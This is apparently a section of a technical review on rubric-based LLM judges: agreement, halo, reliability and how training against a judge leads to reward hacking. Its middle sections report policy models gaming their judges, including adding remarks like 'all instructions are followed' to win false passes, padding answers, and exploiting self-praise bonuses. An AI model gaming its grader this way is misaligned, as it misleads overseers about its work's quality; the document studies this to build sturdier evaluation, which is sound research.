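On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The filter didn't use those labels, so agreement among the judges must have carried some information about which criteria they marked as people did. However, a criterion's score correlated with human agreement at only 0.127. The correlations were higher on two groups of financial tasks, at 0.589 and 0.558, but the reference labels for those tasks came from a language model,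 so the results can't show agreement with people.

The filter also removed more than half of the financial criteria, keeping 286 of 624 in one group and 81 of 195 in the other. Dropping criteria can raise average agreement even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Suppose a judge matches people on 95% of answers for each of six easy criteria and 65% for each of four hard ones. Its average agreement is 83%, and removing the hard criteria raises it to 95%.

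Dropping a criterion because judges disagree on it makes sense if its wording is too vague to apply consistently. But judges may also disagree because a criterion is hard, and the hard criteria may be the most important ones, such as whether legal advice fits the client's situation. If that criterion is dropped, a model could get worse at tailoring its advice without any change in its score. Filtering by agreement can also keep criteria on which the judges share a mistake. If every judge marks learners' grammar one level too low, they agree perfectly and the criterion is kept. To find out which of these has happened, developers need human labels for some of the criteria they keep and some of those they drop.

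## Does agreement hold up when a model is trained against the judge?

Researchers usually measure how often a judge agrees with human graders on answers from models that never trained against that judge. Training against the judge makes the policy model write more of whatever the judge passes, including bad answers it passes by mistake, so agreement can fall even though the judge stays the same.

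Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Twenty meet a criterion, two claim to meet it but don't, and the other 78 plainly fail. Judge A wrongly passes the two false claims and grades the rest correctly. Judge B never passes a bad answer, but it fails five of the 20 good ones at random. Judge A agrees with people 98% of the time and judge B 95%, so A looks like the better choice by this measure.

During training, however, judge A rewards a false claim as much as a good answer, and the false claim is easier to write. If the model eventually writes only false claims, judge A will pass all 100 answers and agree with people on none of them. Judge B's mistakes slow training, but good answers still earn more than bad ones on average. False failures do lasting harm mainly when they are consistent. If judge B failed every short answer, for example, the model would learn to write long ones.

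Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that policy models can exploit a more accurate judge more often than a less accurate one. They studied judges that check final answers to maths problems. On hard problems, the models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The best predictor of exploitation was how often the model already produced a flawed answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

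### Two judges and a reference panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers on the same criteria but never supplied the reward.

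| | Medical: GPT-4o-mini | Medical: GPT-OSS-120B | Science: GPT-4o-mini | Science: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 with human experts | 76.3 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| False passes before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| False failures before training | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| New passes that the panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

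The false passes and false failures are judged against the panel's majority vote and given as shares of all criteria. If the panel marked about 70% of the criteria as unmet, which roughly fits its scores for the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini passed about 15% of the unmet medical criteria and about 28% of the unmet science criteria.

The last row gives the share, by weight, of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 training steps and counted a criterion as newly passed if the judge had failed it at the previous check but now passed it. If the judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the figure is 40%.

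The two judges differ by only 4 to 6 points in their agreement with experts, but training against GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false passes as training against the other. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the medical model kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The false share of new passes climbed from 39% to 65%, though part of that increase may have come from real improvement slowing down, which would leave fewer correct new passes.

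Scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training against GPT-4o-mini raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training against GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 0.319, and it ended at 0.316. Even the weaker judge improved the model by this measure. Stopping early would have kept more of the gain, but GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show the decline.

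Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They show the policy model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the same model doesn't see the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the model has learned to write such answers without it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

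These results come from one training run per setting, and the reference is a panel of models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with experts about as closely as the panel members did, which scored 79.4 to 81.3, so experts might have accepted some of its passes that the panel rejected. The experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, not answers from a model trained to satisfy the judge.

### Which answers fool the judge?

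Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong passes by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. A judge would make this mistake if it passed the hiking reply's headers for being bold when the criterion also required italics and underlining. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

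These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy model seems to have produced more near misses rather than new ways of fooling the judges. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many of these wrong passes, although it would also change the criteria's weights unless developers adjusted them.

Some policy models learn to mislead the judge. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions, using a judge they had fine-tuned on experts' marks. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge into passing them. He et al. then added two criteria to every rubric: the reply must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

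They report that the two criteria solved the problem and that the fine-tuned judge was harder to exploit than the original Maverick. Both findings are qualitative, with one printed example each. In the first, a model trained without the extra criteria wrote number jokes for a kindergarten class, explained after each joke how it met the requirements, and then repeated the whole set. The model trained with the criteria just wrote the jokes. In the second, a model trained against the original judge wrote a party invitation and kept rewriting it to get the number of exclamation marks right. The model trained against the fine-tuned judge wrote a single clean invitation, but used ten exclamation marks where the prompt allowed five. The examples illustrate the problem but can't show how often it occurred or how much either remedy helped.

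Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much damage a biased judge could do by giving answers a bonus of 0.5 for praising themselves. A Qwen3-4B model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. On an instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Rewarding self-praise can therefore leave a model worse than before training, but the bonus was deliberately large, so these scores don't show how much damage an ordinary judge's bias would do. The model did not exploit the bias in two of the eight combinations of bias and task that the researchers tried.

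### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the medical model trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one. The three panel models judged which answer was better, once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where both methods produced a majority winner, the trained model won 86% of the time with the rubric, but the untrained model won 82% of the time without it.

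The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model went from meeting 27.6% to 42.5% of the criteria that reward an answer for including something, which made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. For criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, which made up only 8.6%, the share it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

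A weighted sum encourages this because it gives the same credit for an easy criterion as for a hard one of equal weight. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a reminder to stay hydrated can add as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Responses in that study lost no points for recommending a needless high-risk test, because no criterion penalized it.

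The panel's preference for the untrained model probably overstates the harm. The instructions for judging without the rubric ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The factual correctness scale also counted false claims, so a longer answer could score lower even with the same proportion of false claims. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. But the large loss of conciseness is hard to dismiss, and a higher HealthBench score wouldn't reveal it, because about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards including content.

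Training against a better judge reduced the decline in quality but did not prevent it. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality on medical questions 2.26 points lower after training against GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 points lower after training against GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

### All-or-nothing and partial rewards

In their instruction-following experiments, He and colleagues also compared three ways of turning the judge's marks into a reward. The scores below are the percentages of AdvancedIF replies that o3-mini judged to meet every criterion.

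| Training reward | Complex requests | Earlier instructions | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The gain from 51.4 to 58.1 is substantial, and it's reassuring that a different judge, o3-mini, marked the final test. The model also improved from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, another benchmark with rubrics. However, o3-mini may share some of the training judge's errors, and no people marked the final replies. On IFEval, where programs check whether replies follow the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room to improve.

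He and colleagues give the mixed reward an average of 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8. The printed average is the same as the score for complex requests, so it may be a copying error. With the corrected average, the mixed reward ranks last instead of second. The fractional reward's scores also look odd, because they are the only ones in which the model does better on earlier instructions than on complex requests. If those two scores were swapped by mistake, the fractional reward does worse than the all-or-nothing reward in every category.

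The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because the benchmark uses the same rule. The judge's mistakes also affect it differently. If a judge has a 20% chance of wrongly passing each unmet criterion, and its errors are independent, a reply that fails one criterion has a 20% chance of a full reward, but one that fails three has only a 0.8% chance (0.2³). The fractional reward increases with every false pass. But if the model has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it meets every criterion in 21% of its replies on a seven-criterion rubric and in only about 1% on a 20-criterion rubric. An all-or-nothing reward would therefore give the model very few successes to learn from on long rubrics.

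### Does closer agreement produce a better model?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five judges. Their method shows the model parts of the rubric as hints during training and gradually removes them. They measured each judge's agreement with expert labels (kappa) on 940 criteria, then used GPT-4.1 to score the trained models on two medical benchmarks.

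| Judge used in training | Kappa with experts | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The judge with the lowest agreement produced the weakest trained model, so agreement is useful for ruling out poor judges but much less useful for choosing among the rest. Models trained against two judges with the same kappa of 0.74 scored 7.7 points apart on HealthBench, while raising kappa from 0.76 to 0.80 added only 0.2 points. With 940 labels, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so some of these differences in agreement may not be real.

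Kappa also treats false passes and false failures the same, so one of the two judges with the same kappa may have been more lenient than the other. Zhou and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. Training against even the weakest judge, which was the same model as the untrained policy, nearly doubled the HealthBench score. A model can evidently learn from its own verdicts when it applies an expert's rubric.

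The rubric can matter as much as the judge. Zhou and colleagues altered the rubrics and trained the model again, this time without hints:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.4 | 61.8 |
| Original | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 62.0 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 62.1 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 61.9 |
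| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | 61.8 |
| Rewards and penalties reversed | 4.3 | 61.2 |

The rubric still produced about 70% of the original gain after half of its criteria were removed. In the version with hints, removing half the criteria lowered the score by 8.3 points, similar to the 7.5 points lost by replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge.

Scores on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, hardly changed under any rubric. Training seems to have changed what the model put in its answers much more than what it knew about medicine. That fits the gains in completeness Mahmoud and colleagues found. A large HealthBench gain therefore may not reflect an equally large gain in medical ability.

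### Important criteria and teachable criteria

A criterion can be important without helping the model learn. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, explain this with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward *R*ᵢ becomes an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

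$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If all the answers pass a criterion, or all fail it, it adds the same amount to every reward. Subtracting the mean removes that amount, so the criterion doesn't change how the answers' rewards compare, however large its weight.

Tyagi and colleagues measured how common this is for two untrained models on 1,300 prompts. On 17% to 26% of the criteria, all the answers to a prompt passed, and on another 20% to 33%, none did. These criteria together carried 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories. The weights that humans assigned to the criteria were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts on them varied.

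Their method, POW3R, temporarily gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. Leaving out some smoothing, the new weight is

$$\tilde w_j = w_j \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\frac{s_j}{\bar s}\right), \qquad s_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the human weight, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that pass, and *s̄* is the weighted average of *s*ⱼ in the criterion's category. *λ* controls how much the weights respond, and "clip" keeps the multiplier within fixed limits.

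Suppose a medical category has two criteria. "Names the dangerous drug interaction" has a weight of 5, but no answer meets it. "Asks about other medicines" has a weight of 2, and half the answers meet it. With *λ* at 0.5 and limits of 0.5 and 2, the weights become 2.5 and 4, so the second criterion's share of the category's total weight rises from 29% to 62%. The first criterion keeps some weight, so an answer that meets it will earn some reward. The final evaluation uses the original weights.

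The 45% to 51% is less wasteful than it sounds, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If these two criteria were the whole rubric, reweighting would not change the advantages. POW3R can help only by changing the relative weights of criteria that separate the answers, including those in other categories.

In tests with three models on each of two datasets, POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level of performance in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Its gain in final quality over ordinary GRPO seems modest. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) later reported that its own method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, which puts POW3R about 0.9 points ahead of GRPO.

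POW3R also depends on the judge's accuracy, because the judge's errors can make verdicts vary between answers. If half the answers contain a false claim that the judge accepts, the criterion will look teachable and gain weight. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses a related problem by marking each answer several times and dropping criteria with unreliable verdicts. Repeated marking can reveal inconsistent verdicts, but it can't detect a false claim that the judge accepts every time.

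## Do scores on separate criteria measure separate things?

A developer can look for a model's weaknesses by comparing its scores on different criteria. If its essays average 3.8 out of 5 for grammar and 2.9 for argument, the developer might collect more training data on argument. This only makes sense if the two scores measure different things. A judge that bases every score on one overall assessment of the essay might give 3.4 for both, and scoring more criteria would then add no information.

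This effect of a general impression on separate scores is called halo, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. A high correlation between criteria doesn't prove halo, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch point out that correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. The raters may have given helpful answers too much credit for correctness, but wrong answers are also rarely helpful.

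### Telling halo from real correlation

To separate the two explanations, researchers estimate the score each answer should get from a given grader, then look at how the actual scores differ from these estimates. In the invented example below, two judges score four essays out of 10. Each expected score reflects the essay's overall quality, estimated from many graders' scores, and the judge's severity.

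| Essay | Expected score | Judge A: grammar | Judge A: argument | Judge B: grammar | Judge B: argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Correlation of scores** | | **1.00** | | **0.71** | |
| **Correlation of residuals** | | **1.00** | | **0.00** | |

A residual is the actual score minus the expected one. Whenever judge A is too generous about an essay's grammar, it is equally generous about the argument, which suggests a halo effect. Judge B's residuals on the two criteria are unrelated, but its scores still have a correlation of 0.71 because the better essays are better on both criteria.

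In practice, the expected scores come from a statistical model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, uses a many-facet Rasch model, which educational researchers developed for human examiners. Leaving out a term for repeated scoring, it is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the grader gives level *k*, *θ*ₙ is the quality of essay *n*, *α*ⱼ is the severity of grader *j*, *δ*_d is the difficulty of criterion *d*, and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of reaching level *k* from the level below. One more point of severity has the same effect as one less point of quality.

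The method can miss halo that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long essays, the model counts length as part of quality, and the halo doesn't appear in the residuals. The method can also count real links between particular criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary, as halo, because those links can remain in the residuals.

### Halo in essay judges

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times, giving all five official competency scores in a single reply each time. The average correlation between a judge's scores on different competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. After the statistical model removed overall quality and severity, the residual correlation averaged 0.264 across judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova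 2 Lite.

Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite agreed with human graders about equally well on total scores, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.50, although Nova 2 Lite had three times as much halo. A developer who needs only total scores might see little difference between them, but Sonnet 4.5 is probably the better choice for a profile of scores by criterion.

Sunkavalli also compared the judges with trained human raters. The Brazilian data don't identify individual raters, so the human figures came from two sets of English essays. The human raters' residual halo was at most 0.07 in one set and 0.26 in the other, and 0.148 when pooled. The judges' average exceeded the pooled figure by 0.116, just above the preregistered margin of 0.10. But the judges and the human raters marked different essays, in different languages and with different rubrics.

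To make the comparison fairer, Sunkavalli had 11 judges score the English essays on the traits that the people had used, and fitted one model per set to everyone's scores. The result reversed:

| English essays | Judges' residual halo | Judges' median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Adding 11 judges to the model raised the two human raters' residual halo from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36, even though their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because the model's estimate of an essay's quality had included any opinion the two raters shared, but now mostly reflected the judges' opinion. If the human raters liked an essay more than the judges did, they now had positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo even if they scored each trait carefully.

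The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the human raters, and the first may have been unfair to the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison was added after the result of the first was known. There is good evidence that judges differ from each other in halo, but not that they have more of it than trained people.

### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

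When a judge scores each criterion and then gives its own overall verdict, instead of leaving a formula to combine the scores, the criterion scores may not explain the verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges such as GPT-4o to compare answers on five criteria and overall, without telling them how much each criterion should count. Across the models tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

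These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdict, since a judge could form an overall opinion and then score style to match. A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Changing one important fact in each of a model's answers lowered its overall score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is uneven, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only one fact. Still, a judge that barely penalizes a major error doesn't measure correctness well. These judges are old, so the exact weights probably don't apply to current ones.

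Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure of this problem called schematic adherence. It is the share of variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores can explain. They first fit a weighted sum of the criterion scores *f*ᵢⱼ to the verdicts *o*ᵢ:

$$\hat o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat o_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2}$$

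They then fit a second version that adds squares and products of the scores, so that, for example, style can count for less when correctness is low. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two *R*² values. These are the results for four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests:

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
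| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, summarize the range as 0.10 to 0.74 and treat the unexplained part as a sign of hidden bias. Some of it could also be noise. For example, the software recorded a tie when it couldn't extract a score from a judge's reply, which would weaken the link between the criteria and the verdict.

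When adherence is 0.10, a developer can't use the criterion scores to explain why a model lost. High adherence isn't enough either, because a judge that gives every criterion the same score as its overall verdict has perfect adherence and complete halo. Most pairs of criteria in the 2025 study had rank correlations above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues interpret as a failure to tell the criteria apart. They may be right, but the correlations don't control for overall quality, so they also reflect real differences in it.

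Developers can avoid the adherence problem by calculating the total from the criterion scores alone, as in the weighted average for the hiking reply. A halo effect may still influence all of those scores.

### Which criteria do judges score reliably?

Random error can make criteria look more separate than they are. If two criteria measure exactly the same quality, but half the variance in each set of scores is independent noise, the correlation between the scores will be only 0.5. A low correlation is therefore evidence of separate qualities only if the judge scores both criteria reliably.

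Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured reliability for each criterion. Item response theory is a family of models, including the Rasch model, that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. In this study, the texts take the place of the students, and four nearly identical versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. Besides the original, there was a version with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The probability that a text of quality *θ* gets at least score *k* with prompt *p* is

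$$P(Y \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk}))$$

Here *β*ₚₖ is the quality at which that probability reaches one half, and *α*ₚ is how sharply the probability rises with quality. If *θ* is 1, *β*ₚₖ is 0.5 and *α*ₚ is 2, the probability is 0.73.

Reliability compares the spread of the estimated qualities with their average uncertainty:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \overline{\sigma^2}}$$

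A value of 0.7, the usual minimum, means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between texts and 30% is measurement error. The table gives the range across seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for some criteria.

| Texts | Criterion | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Coherence | 0.84–0.94 |
| News summaries | Fluency | 0.81–0.92 |
| News summaries | Consistency with the article | 0.55–0.91 |
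| Assistant replies | Complexity | 0.77–0.89 |
| Assistant replies | Correctness | 0.54–0.76 |
| Assistant replies | Coherence | 0.40–0.68 |
| Chat replies | Engagingness | 0.70–0.87 |
| Chat replies | Groundedness (yes/no) | 0.70–0.73 |
| Chat replies | Understandability (yes/no) | 0.34–0.53 |

Reliability depends on the texts as well as the criterion. Every judge scored coherence reliably for summaries, but none reached 0.7 for assistant replies, plausibly because nearly all the replies are coherent, which leaves little real variation to measure. The same could explain the low reliability for understandability, though its yes/no marks also carry less information than graded ones. When Choi and colleagues replaced three-point scales for naturalness, coherence and engagingness with five-point scales, reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95. Seven-point scales did not consistently raise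 it further.

Combining more detailed instructions with written reasoning made understandability scores more reliable, but their reliability still reached only 0.46 to 0.67. The same change brought reliability on groundedness below 0.7 for five of the seven judges. A longer prompt can make scores more reliable on one criterion and less reliable on another.

Like repeatability, this kind of reliability doesn't show that a judge scores the right thing.

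### Four summary criteria, three kinds of grader

In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers rated each of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts distinguished between the four criteria, but the crowd workers rated them almost interchangeably, so a profile based on the crowd's scores would add little to their average.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on these summaries, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The relationships between the judges' four scores resembled the experts' more than the crowd workers', but neither judge grouped the criteria as the experts did. These judges are therefore better suited than the crowd workers to diagnosing a model's weaknesses, though the profiles they produce could still differ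 from an expert's.

The judges agreed least with the experts on fluency. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 on the other criteria. The judges' rubric may partly explain this. It penalized formatting problems, and all the summaries are in lower case, so the judges may have scored them all lower than the experts did. A consistent gap of this kind lowers alpha, as it does weighted kappa, and can make it negative when both sets of scores vary little.

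Haldar and colleagues also looked for separate criteria inside the judges. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, they selected the features that were active more often on summaries the experts rated highly or more often on those rated poorly. They repeated the selection on random halves of the data. The two halves shared 86% of the selected features in Gemma and 83% in Qwen for the same criterion, compared with 62% and 40% for different criteria.

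Haldar and colleagues conclude that the judges represent the criteria differently. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the expert ratings used to select features also changed with the criterion. Even if a judge's hidden state were the same for all four prompts, selecting features with fluency ratings would give a different set from selecting them with relevance ratings. A better test would use the same set of ratings with all four prompts.

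### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

If a judge scores all the criteria in one reply, its first score can influence the rest. Asking for each score separately removes that influence, although the same general impression can still affect every score. Sunkavalli tested separate scoring with six cheap judges on 125 essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease.

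This is the best direct evidence for separate grading, but lower halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their replies. Grading each criterion in a separate reply gives each score its own random error, which would lower the residual correlation even if the judge distinguished the criteria no better. *RubricEval* found that judges are more accurate when they mark one criterion at a time, which makes a real benefit more likely.

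Grading criteria separately costs less than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch found that it cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric grading with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though a change in request routing may have affected the DeepSeek figure. The errors their judges shared were about as common with both methods, so separate grading doesn't seem to fix them.

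Seeing the whole rubric can also help a judge keep the criteria separate. If an answer omits an important fact, a judge that sees both "complete" and "correct" can count the omission only under "complete", while a judge that sees one criterion at a time may penalize it under both, which makes the scores overlap more. Clearly defining what each criterion excludes would reduce this risk.

Developers should score criteria the same way throughout a project, whether jointly or separately. In the 2025 study of schematic adherence, switching between the two methods changed the scores greatly but preserved the ranking of the models. A team that switched halfway through a project could mistake the change in scores for progress, and would need to refit any mapping from those scores to the human scale.

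Separate grading is the better default for a diagnostic profile, while whole-rubric grading may be enough for a total score. Developers can check their judge by editing answers so that the mark for only one criterion should change. For example, if they remove the bold type from the headers of a hiking reply, the header mark should fall and the marks for trail order and duration should stay the same. They also need to grade the unedited replies twice, because some marks change between runs even when the reply is the same. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items.

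## How do category scores show where a model is weak?

A judge that scores criteria separately gives a developer a set of scores for each answer. Finding a model's general weaknesses requires combining scores from many prompts, but many criteria apply to only one prompt. The usual solution is to group similar criteria into categories and average the scores in each category.

Developers can group prompts by situation, such as emergencies, and a low score for a group suggests that the model handles that situation badly. They can also group criteria by the quality they measure, such as accuracy, where a low score suggests that the model's answers lack that quality.

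### Two models with the same total

Suppose two models answer the same four health questions, two of which are about emergencies, and a judge marks each answer on three criteria (1 for met, 0 for not met).

| Question | A: accurate | A: complete | A: clear | B: accurate | B: complete | B: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain (emergency) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Allergic reaction (emergency) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
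| Sore throat (routine) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor sleep (routine) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share met** | **100%** | **0%** | **100%** | **50%** | **50%** | **100%** |

Both models meet eight of the 12 criteria, or 67%. Model A leaves something out of every answer. The bottom row shows this, but the prompt categories don't, because Model A scores 67% on both emergencies and routine questions. Model B is weak on emergencies, where it scores 33%, compared with 100% on routine questions. Grouping its scores by criterion hides this and makes it look mediocre on accuracy and completeness. A developer who grouped scores only by criterion or only by prompt would misunderstand one of the models.

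The totals are equal only because every criterion counts the same. If accuracy counts three times as much as each of the others, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. If completeness counts three times as much, A scores 40% and B still scores 60%. Splitting completeness into three criteria would have the same effect as tripling its weight if every answer met all three or missed all three. The number of criteria in a category therefore affects the total even when nobody meant to make that category more important.

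A category with few points can also have a very volatile score. In an example from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, a woman with diabetes asks about starting insulin. The rubric has 22 positive points, 5 of them for accuracy, and deducts 8 for inventing clinical information. HealthBench divides the points earned by the positive points available, so an otherwise perfect answer with one invented fact scores 14/22 (0.64) overall but −3/5 (−0.6) on accuracy.

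### HealthBench's themes

HealthBench uses both kinds of category. Each of its 5,000 conversations belongs to one of seven themes, and each criterion belongs to one of five axes. The table lists the themes and scores that *Does the Citation Matter?* gives for Google's AI Overviews.

| Theme | What the model has to do | Conversations | Clinical score | Inaccurate or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
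| Emergency referrals | Recognize emergencies and direct people to care | 482 | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handle ambiguous symptoms and changing evidence | 1,071 | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Match the user's level of knowledge | 919 | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Response depth | Give the right amount of detail | 360 | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Health data tasks | Write clinical notes and handle health records | 477 | 35.8% | 16.4% |
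| Context seeking | Notice missing information and ask for it | 594 | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Global health | Adapt to local conditions and resources | 1,097 | 19.5% | 18.3% |

The clinical score is the average share of the available points that an Overview earned on accuracy and completeness. The last column is the share of Overviews that met at least one penalty criterion for accuracy, among those whose rubric had one. The scores cover 3,474 Overviews, only 66 of them on health data tasks.

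The two measures show different weaknesses. Global health has by far the lowest clinical score but a fairly low rate of inaccurate or harmful statements, which suggests that the Overviews mostly left out useful information. Response depth has a much better clinical score but the highest rate of such statements. A developer would probably look for omissions in global health and false claims in response depth.

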